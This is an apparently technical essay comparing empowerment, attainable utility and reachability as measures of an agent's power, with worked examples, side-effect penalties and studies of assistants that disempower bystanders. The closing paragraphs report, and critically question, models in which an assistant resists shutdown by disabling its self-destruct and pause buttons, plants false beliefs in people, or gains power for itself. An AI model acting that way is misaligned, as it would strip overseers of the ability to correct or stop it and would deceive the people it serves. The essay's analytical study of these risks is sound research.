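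*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the flow from actions to later observations. For actions A₁, …, Aₙ, each followed by an observation O₁, …, Oₙ, it is

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})=\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};O_t\mid O_{1:t-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation, given the earlier observations. The agent that always goes to the kitchen scores 0, because its destination is already certain. An agent that presses each button with equal probability scores 1 bit, because predicting its destination requires knowing the button as well as the coin.

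In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) restate the conservation law that the mutual information between actions and observations is the sum of the directed information in each direction. They call the directed information from observations to actions the agent's plasticity. The kitchen-bound agent has 1 bit of plasticity and no influence. When observations don't affect actions, plasticity is zero, and the directed information from actions to observations equals the mutual information.

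Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all policies that may react to observations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version whose output is the full sequence of states, and show that it is never smaller than the original empowerment. This is because the policies still include scripts and the sequence still includes the final state.

Yet directed information can overstate the agent's power. Suppose the machine shows the coin only after the agent has pressed a button. The agent can't use the coin, so every policy leads to the kitchen half the time and attainable utility is 0.5. But anyone who sees both the coin and where the agent ends up can work out which button it pressed, so directed information is still 1 bit. The record splits the kitchen into "kitchen after heads" and "kitchen after tails", and does the same to the garden. Each button becomes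 a mystery ticket with two possible destinations. Attainable utility would be 0.617 if the agent's goals treated all four as different places, but an agent that only wants to be in the kitchen gains nothing.

The same example contradicts the claim by Abel and colleagues that restricting their measure to open-loop agents recovers Klyubin's definition. Klyubin's definition uses only the last observation and gives 0 bits here. Abel and colleagues' measure gives 1 bit even for an agent that presses blindly, because the earlier observation of the coin helps to decode the press.

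### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed a third closed-loop version. Its output is the final state alone, as in the original, but its input is the whole history of actions and intermediate states:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\; I(S_{T+1};\,S_1,\dots,S_T,\,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0)$$

The maximum is over sets of policies with one policy per time step, and each policy may depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

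To calculate it, Tiomkin and colleagues extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Start with a random policy for each time step.
2. For every final state, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each history is, given that the agent ended there.
3. Update every policy. An action gets more probability if the rest of the history will carry a lot of information about the final state, and if the final state will make the history so far easy to identify.
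4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policies stop changing.

The computation required grows quickly with the horizon because the number of possible histories does. In ordinary open-loop calculations, the number of action sequences also grows, but the growth is worse with policies. However, the updates for different time steps can run in parallel.

Without noise, process empowerment equals the open-loop version. Tiomkin and colleagues argue this briefly and confirm it numerically, while their appendix proves the formulas behind the algorithm. A proof of the equality needs only three steps:

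1. The starting state and the actions determine every intermediate state. Adding those states to the input therefore adds no information, and I(S_{T+1}; S, A) = I(S_{T+1}; A).
2. A policy that reacts to predictable states behaves like a script, or like a random choice among scripts. The two maxima therefore range over the same distributions of action sequences.
3. Both definitions now maximise the same quantity over the same set.

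With noise, the intermediate states carry information of their own. If the agent sees the full state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the definition simplifies to

$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\big[H(S_{T+1})-H(S_{T+1}\mid S_T,A_T)\big]$$

Process empowerment subtracts only the noise in the last step, so randomness from earlier steps stays in the score as if the agent had produced it.

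In an extreme case, a display shows the result of the 16-place spinner one step before the agent arrives. The final place is then perfectly predictable from the history, so process empowerment is 4 bits, even though nothing the agent does has any effect.

| Case | Reachability (states) | Scripts to place (bits) | Policies to place (bits) | Directed information (bits) | Process empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility |
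|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin shown before the press | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Coin shown after the press, before arrival | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Coin never shown | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Spinner with 16 places, result shown before arrival | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.500 |

Only the capacity from policies to the final place is above zero exactly when the agent has some control over where it ends up.

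Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They suggest a purer version that averages out the intermediate observations and keeps only the information between actions and the final state, but they have no convergent algorithm for it yet. That version may have a deeper problem. In the coin example, an agent that sees the coin and chooses evenly between the kitchen and the garden presses each button equally often for each destination. Without the coin's result, nobody could infer the destination from the button, so the agent would score 0 bits despite having complete control. The best score under any policy would be about 0.12 bits.

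### Windy Bridge, Hallway and Race

Tiomkin and colleagues tested process empowerment in three grid worlds. The first, *Windy Bridge*, has a narrow strip on the left and a large open area on the right, connected by a bridge three steps long with water on both sides. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability α the wind moves it to a random neighbouring cell instead. If it falls into the water, it can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is 0.

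They calculated both kinds of empowerment for every cell. The open-loop score fell toward the middle of the bridge and then rose, so an agent that always moved to a cell with a higher score would stay on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. Averaged over all cells, the two scores were equal at α = 0. Both fell as the wind grew stronger, but the open-loop score fell faster. At α = 0.3, average process empowerment was 2.49 nats, or about 3.6 bits.

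In the other two worlds, the agent can change only its velocity, so it has to plan ahead. With probability α, noise moves it to one of the eight neighbouring states. Otherwise, with probability ζ, it takes the action that most increases its empowerment. The rest of the time, it follows an "oracle", a ready-made policy for a simpler version of the task.

In *Hallway*, the oracle always heads right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle stands in the middle. Without noise, an agent that follows only the oracle gets stuck in the horseshoe from one of the three starting rows. Adding either kind of empowerment, calculated with a horizon of T = 3, guides it around the obstacle. When α is 0.2 or more, process empowerment still does this, but open-loop empowerment does not. Process empowerment also stayed higher on average over a much wider range of noise levels and values of ζ.

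In *Race*, a faulty oracle usually drives the agent around a circular track, but in a few states it pushes the agent off, which is fatal. Process empowerment kept the agent on course both without noise and at α = 0.25, where open-loop empowerment almost completely failed.

Hallway and Race are demonstrations more than measurements, since Tiomkin and colleagues plot paths without reporting success rates. Process empowerment differs from the open-loop version both by letting the agent react and by counting earlier noise, and the experiments don't separate these effects in any of the three worlds. The simple bridge with gusts shows that restricting the agent to scripts is enough by itself to make a crossing look bad. Reactions probably explain much of the improvement on the Windy Bridge too, and comparing process empowerment there with the capacity from policies to final states would show how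 much.

### A correction that counts chance

A similar issue affects one of Gregor and colleagues' algorithms. Their first algorithm, which picks an option at the start and follows it, was hard to train with neural networks. The second treats the whole path as the option, so nobody has to fix the number of options in advance. It rewards each action according to how much knowing the final state helps in inferring that action.

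Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that this reward is biased in random environments if the aim is to maximise the information between path and final state. That information is a sum of two parts:

$$\sum_t I(A_t;S_f\mid \text{history before } A_t)\;+\;\sum_t I(S_{t+1};S_f\mid \text{history up to } A_t)$$

Here S_f is the final state. The first sum is the average reward in the second algorithm, assuming perfect inference. The second sum is missing from that reward, and is zero when every transition is certain. Kwon proposed two corrections that estimate the second sum, one with a model of the transition probabilities and the other with a mixture of normal distributions.

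In noisy test worlds, the original algorithm reached only nearby states, while the corrected ones also reached distant states. Kwon also tried a 15 × 15 world with 35 rooms, where most rooms were worth 1 point and one was worth 100. The original algorithm learned to enter the closest room. The version with the mixture model learned to head for the valuable room and to enter a nearby one if chance had made the valuable room unreachable.

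The correction clearly helps exploration, but it makes the score a worse measure of control. A path includes its final state, so the information between them is simply the entropy of the final state, as Kwon's own derivation shows. The missing sum is the part that chance contributes. For the four cases in the table above, the corrected scores would be 1, 1, 1 and 4 bits, which are the logarithms of plain reachability. The uncorrected reward would give 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the capacity from policies to places. (The two don't always match.)

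In an experiment by Gregor and colleagues, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but chance decided which images of the chosen digits appeared, from a set of 60,000. There were 100 possible pairs of digits, and the trained agent scored 6.6 bits, the equivalent of 99.5 states. The entropy of the final pair of images could be almost 32 bits, about 25 of them from the random choice of handwriting.

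### How much of Turner's criticism this answers

In an appendix to their paper on POWER, Turner and colleagues object to empowerment's arbitrary horizon, which ignores the agent's discount rate, and to its counterintuitive results in cases like the hub with spokes and the two buildings described earlier. They describe none of these cases as random. Without noise, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment over final states are equal, so allowing the agent to react changes nothing by itself.

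Their suggested fix, counting whole paths instead of final states, distinguishes the two buildings. It also distinguishes the agent that can stay at a neighbouring state from the one that must return immediately. Over two steps, the first agent has four possible paths and the second has three. Over many steps, the first gains 1 bit per step and the second about 0.69.

At the hub with eight spokes, the agent chooses a spoke on every other step, so the total number of bits grows without limit while the average per step approaches 1.5. Turner and colleagues mention paths produced by stationary policies, which apply the same rule each time the agent is in a given state. If these policies are also deterministic, the agent has eight possible paths and 3 bits at every horizon.

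Recording the path deals with the examples but not the objection about time. Someone still has to choose a horizon, and a choice in the distant future counts as much as one now. When the agent's discount rate is known, POWER handles time more naturally by discounting.

Recording the path also causes a problem that appears only with noise. When the agent sees the coin after pressing a button, the path shows which button it pressed, so empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent can't choose where to go. The original empowerment handles this case correctly, but not the buildings. Neither output works in every case, because whether the path matters depends on the agent's goals.

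### The disagreements that remain

Feedback helps only when what has happened changes what the agent should do next. On the panel whose buttons stall 20% of the time, a script that presses the kitchen button twice reaches the kitchen with probability 0.96. An agent that watches can't do better, because after a stall it would just press the same button again. But on the bridge, the right lean depends on the gust, so the agent has to feel the gust.

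When feedback helps, it enlarges the attainable set. If the agent sees the coin, the set grows from a single point, even odds of the kitchen and the garden, to the whole line between certainty of the kitchen and certainty of the garden. Closed-loop empowerment from policies to outcomes and attainable utility both depend on this larger set, but they still measure its size differently.

The one-step reversals therefore still occur. For example, an agent might face three buttons whose wiring depends on a dial with three settings, and misread the dial 15% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two settings. Even though the agent makes full use of what it sees, its attainable set is the same as for three doors that work 85% of the time. Two doors that always work still give it more empowerment and less attainable utility than the three buttons.

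The handwriting also stays random for the agent with the handwritten digits, which reacts at every step but can't choose it. If the agent wants one particular image, its 6.6 bits overstate its power, as with the mystery tickets.

Plain reachability still counts two places whether or not the agent sees the coin, so it doesn't reflect the control the agent gains by seeing it. The sum of success probabilities, however, rises from 1 to 2 when the agent can look before it presses.

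## What agents do when they are scored by each measure

An agent that acts to raise its score may change its situation as well as choose among existing ones, and the three measures reward different changes. Suppose the agent has two doors that always work and can install a third. The third can be an ordinary door, which leads to one new place, or a lottery door, which leads to one of sixteen new places, chosen at random when the agent walks through. As before, the agent acts once and stays where it ends up, and rewards are independent and uniform.

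| Doors | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure doors | 2 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Two sure doors and an ordinary third | 3 | 1.585 | 0.750 |
| Two sure doors and a lottery door | 18 | 1.585 | 0.711 |

An agent that maximises plain reachability installs the lottery door. As with the mystery tickets, the random draw behind that door lowers attainable utility but doesn't affect empowerment.

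The reachability maximiser could gain even more by damaging its own equipment. A fault that sent one trip in a million to a random choice among 1,000 otherwise unreachable places would add 1,000 to its score but hardly change the other two measures.

Removing randomness also has different effects on the three scores:

| Change | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
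| Repair two buttons that slip 10% of the time | 2 → 2 | 0.531 → 1 | 0.633 → 0.667 |
| Give each mystery ticket one fixed destination instead of four | 8 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0.582 → 0.667 |
| Jam the 16-place spinner | 16 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.500 → 0.500 |

An empowerment maximiser has a reason to remove noise only if that noise makes its actions harder to tell apart by their results.

### How many unreliable doors are enough

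Three unreliable doors can have a higher attainable utility than two sure ones. With more doors, each one can be worse. If n doors each work with probability r, and errors are split evenly among the other places, attainable utility is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+r}{2}$$

Two sure doors have an attainable utility of 2/3 and an empowerment of 1 bit. Setting attainable utility equal to 2/3 gives the lowest reliability that an agent maximising it would accept, and setting empowerment equal to 1 bit gives the threshold for an agent maximising empowerment.

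| Number of unreliable doors | Lowest r for attainable utility | Lowest r for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 67% | 81% |
| 8 | 50% | 63% |
| 16 | 42% | 49% |
| 64 | 35% | 31% |

The empowerment maximiser is more cautious than the attainable utility maximiser when there are few doors, but less cautious when there are 64. Attainable utility can't exceed 1, so no number of doors makes up for a reliability below one third. Empowerment has no such ceiling, so an agent maximising it will choose even very unreliable doors if there are enough of them. A reachability maximiser accepts any reliability above zero.

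### Avoiding an unpredictable neighbour

Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), tested whether an empowerment maximiser would keep away from a source of noise. They simulated two round agents on a flat surface. The first agent could turn by up to 45 degrees at each step, and always accelerated in the direction it faced. The second started out heading toward it and behaved in one of three ways:

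- It turned at random at every step.
- It moved in a straight line, which the first agent's model predicted correctly.
- It stayed fixed in place, as an obstacle.

For each starting position, 625 sequences of four turns were simulated ten times each to estimate how much information the turns carried about the first agent's final position and velocity.

Empowerment fell substantially where a collision with the random agent was possible but not certain. It fell much less with the predictable agent and only slightly with the fixed one. Salge and colleagues then let the first agent pick, at each step, the turn that led to the highest empowerment. It collided with the predictable agent on most of its paths but with the random agent on only three.

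The contrast between the two moving agents is good evidence that noise, rather than collision itself, caused the avoidance. The smaller dips are harder to interpret because the method fits a linear relation between turns and results and treats any deviation from it as noise. A sharp bounce can therefore lower the score even when the agent predicts it exactly. Collisions were also harmless in this world. If they had broken the agent's motors, an empowerment maximiser would have avoided the predictable agent too.

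Whether a neighbour's movement counts as noise depends on the agent's model. An agent that learned how its neighbour moved could pass closer without losing empowerment. Salge and colleagues suggest that a short-sighted empowerment maximiser would therefore avoid strangers, while a far-sighted one might approach them to learn to predict them.

An agent might also remove noise instead of avoiding it. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, empowerment maximisers rearranged a world of blocks to protect themselves from hazards and make more of the world accessible. Everything in that world was predictable, so the experiment did not test whether they would also rearrange it to remove noise.

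### Balancing a pendulum in a noisy world

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin and colleagues studied another kind of noise, small random pushes that constantly act on a machine. They point out that a score that rewarded any variety in the final state might lead an agent to settle in front of a television showing white noise, whereas empowerment would not.

The method treats the effect of small actions as approximately linear. It calculates how strongly each push would change the later state, then treats the result as a channel with normally distributed noise. At each moment, the agent takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment.

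In one test, the agent controlled a pendulum that started hanging down. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, since gravity could exert nearly ten times the motor's maximum torque. The agent swung it back and forth until the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, then kept it there with very small corrections. The agent received no reward for keeping the pendulum upright. The same approach balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart.

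These results show that empowerment leads an agent to sensitive states, where a small push makes a large difference, but not that it leads the agent away from noise. In the linear approximation, the random pushes average out when the agent compares actions, so Tiomkin and colleagues drop them from that step.

Including the random pushes could weaken the attraction of the top, because a state that amplifies the motor's push also amplifies a random one. Suppose a single push has variance P, a random disturbance acting in the same way has variance N, both are amplified by a factor s, and the final reading has an error of variance 1. The ratio of signal to noise is then

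$$\frac{s^2P}{s^2N+1}$$

This still rises with s, but it never exceeds P/N. Greater sensitivity helps the agent overcome errors in reading the result, but not disturbances that enter with its own actions.

### Side-effect penalties when things happen by chance

Designers can also use these measures to restrain an agent that has some other task. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step. The penalty compares the agent's actual state with a baseline, and relative reachability penalises the average loss in what the agent can reach:

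$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(\text{baseline};s)-R(\text{actual};s),\,0\big)$$

Turner introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which instead penalises changes in the agent's ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also be able to pursue the right one if its designers later correct its reward.

The baseline determines which events the agent has to answer for. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

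- *The starting state.* The agent pays for every lasting change, including those it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- *Inaction since the start.* The agent pays only for differences from a world in which it never acted. But when its task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, it often collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken, because the vase would have broken without it.
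- *Stepwise inaction.* The agent pays for the difference between its last action and doing nothing at that step. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided both problems with this baseline.

Both tests used predictable events, such as a belt that moved one square per step. If events are random, doing nothing could have led to more than one outcome, and the penalty depends on how the designer chooses among them.

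Suppose a gust knocks over a vase with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does, and the penalty for a difference between a broken and an intact vase is 1 point. The designer can simulate inaction with the same gust that occurred or with a newly drawn one. The table gives the expected total penalty under the stepwise baseline over a long episode, without discounting.

| Agent's action | Same gust, losses only | Same gust, all changes | New gust, losses only | New gust, all changes |
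|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Break it at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Secure it against gusts | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The penalty works as intended if the simulation uses the same gust as the real world. If the simulation draws a new gust, an agent that leaves the vase alone is penalized whenever the real vase falls and the simulated one doesn't. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at each step until the real vase falls, which takes ten steps on average. The expected total penalty is therefore 0.9, the same as for smashing the vase.

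If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, as in the attainable utility version of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent is also penalized when only the simulated vase falls. Smashing the vase then brings half the penalty of leaving it alone. Securing it brings the smallest penalty under either kind of new-gust penalty. This recreates the incentive to interfere that the stepwise baseline was meant to remove, though interfering may be harmless when the object is a vase.

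The designer can easily fix this by averaging over the possible gusts before comparing the two worlds, which returns the penalty for leaving the vase alone to zero.

The published tests give little evidence of how serious this problem is in practice. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and their fast method of calculating delayed effects assumes a deterministic environment. One further test, in which an agent could disable its off switch, was not deterministic, and they reported no results for the stepwise baseline in that test. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation also worked in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, without reducing performance on the task. This is evidence that the method scales, but it doesn't settle how to treat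 random events in the baseline.

Empowerment is harder to turn into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and keep the same empowerment, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply to destroying the sushi. Maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but also encourage interference with other agents.

### Other people as noise

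That interference matters most when an assistant tries to protect or increase one person's power. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a study, each with space for one person. Ben enters one of the rooms first, and Ann doesn't know which. She tries one door, and if Ben is inside, she stays in the corridor.

Ben's free choice has the same effect on Ann as a button that stalls half the time. An assistant could keep Ben out of both rooms or tell Ann which room he has chosen.

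| Assistant's action | Ann's reachability (states) | Ann's empowerment (bits) | Ann's attainable utility | Ben's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 1 |
| Keep Ben out | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Tell Ann where Ben is | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |

Once Ann knows where Ben is, she can choose between the free room and the corridor, which gives her two certain options. Telling her where he is therefore helps her as much as excluding him does, and takes nothing away from him. But an assistant that scores only Ann's empowerment or attainable utility has no reason to prefer telling her. If Ann also has an action that keeps her in the corridor, excluding Ben gives her three certain options while telling her still gives two, so exclusion scores higher on both measures.

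Plain reachability never favours excluding Ben here, but only because it counts the corridor as an extra place where Ann might get stuck.

### How often assistants disempower bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in small grid worlds containing a user and a bystander. Each person kept walking to goals that reappeared elsewhere, and boxes could block their way. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither was rewarded for helping the bystander.

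The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
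| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These percentages count any drop, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. The figures of 27% and 31% suggest that those empowerment maximisers usually left the bystander better off than a random assistant would have. The 96% is much clearer evidence of harm. The same layouts gave 27% with the other objective, which is good evidence that the objective matters.

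Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In another, it built a narrow passage and blocked it. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it wouldn't help the user. The third case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by chance. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, so the choice of baseline matters here as it does for side-effect penalties.

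These three cases look more like ordinary neglect, in which the assistant used shared space as if the bystander's needs didn't matter. None shows an assistant suppressing a person for being unpredictable. Freezing is closer to the mechanism in the corridor, but it became common under goal inference, not empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

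Their explanation for why the empowerment maximiser rarely froze anyone is less convincing. They say its calculations already assume a randomly moving bystander, so it can anticipate the movements. But expecting random movement doesn't make it predictable. In the simulation by Salge and colleagues, modelling the neighbour as random made the agent avoid it. Another possibility is that freezing barely affected the user's score, because the calculation looked only three steps ahead and drew random moves for everyone.

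Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a different set of 110 layouts. The original empowerment maximiser disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

### Counting everyone's power

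A plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh the complete loss of another's options. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that limits such trades. They take each person's individual power I, which combines the chances of attaining different goals, and define the group's power as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where h ranges over people and ξ, which is above 0, sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. At ξ = 1, no gain for one person can make up for another falling from 1 bit to 0, if both started with 1 bit. At ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three such people can't.

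This protects Ben from exclusion. The example ignores discounting and has three goals: the corridor, which is already attained, the kitchen and the study. If Ben chooses freely, his power is log2 3, or 1.585 bits. If the assistant keeps him out of both rooms, his power is 0 and Ann's is 1.585. Excluding him gives the group less power than letting him choose freely, whether ξ is 1 or 2.

But the preference for reliability can still favour limiting Ben's freedom. Suppose the assistant makes Ben always use the kitchen. Ann can then rely on the study but never have the kitchen. If the reliability exponent ζ is 1, one certain room is worth as much to her as two rooms that are each free half the time. If ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the certain room is worth more.

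| Exponents | Group power if Ben chooses freely | Group power if Ben must use the kitchen | Group power if Ben is kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 1, ξ = 1 | 0.263 | 0 | −0.415 |
| ζ = 2, ξ = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.415 |
| ζ = 1, ξ = 2 | 1.469 | 1 | −0.152 |
| ζ = 2, ξ = 2 | 0.848 | 1 | −0.152 |

At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the assistant is indifferent between leaving Ben free and assigning him a room. With stronger protection for the less powerful person, it assigns him the kitchen, because his unpredictability leaves Ann with less power than he has. So adding up everyone's power prevents the most extreme restriction, but a preference for reliability can still lead the assistant to impose a milder one.

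Heitzig and Potham also design the objective to penalize uncertainty about the group's future power. With the relevant parameters set to 1, an even chance of 0 or 4 bits of group power at a single future moment is valued at about 0.91 bits, less than half the average of 2 bits. An assistant could often reduce this uncertainty, for example by keeping its commitments and following social norms that help people anticipate one another.

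Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led to better coordination. They suggest penalising the assistant for the gap between people's beliefs and its own model of how people behave. They add that the assistant could shift power from some people to others, or gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance through research that only it can understand.

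The assistant might also resist being switched off. In one model by Heitzig and Potham, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant leaves its pause button working only if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. It disables its self-destruct button unless the chance of anyone using it is negligible. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase the group's power as the formula measures it. That defence depends on the formula measuring power well, and in the corridor the formula can count Ben's freedom to choose a room as a loss.
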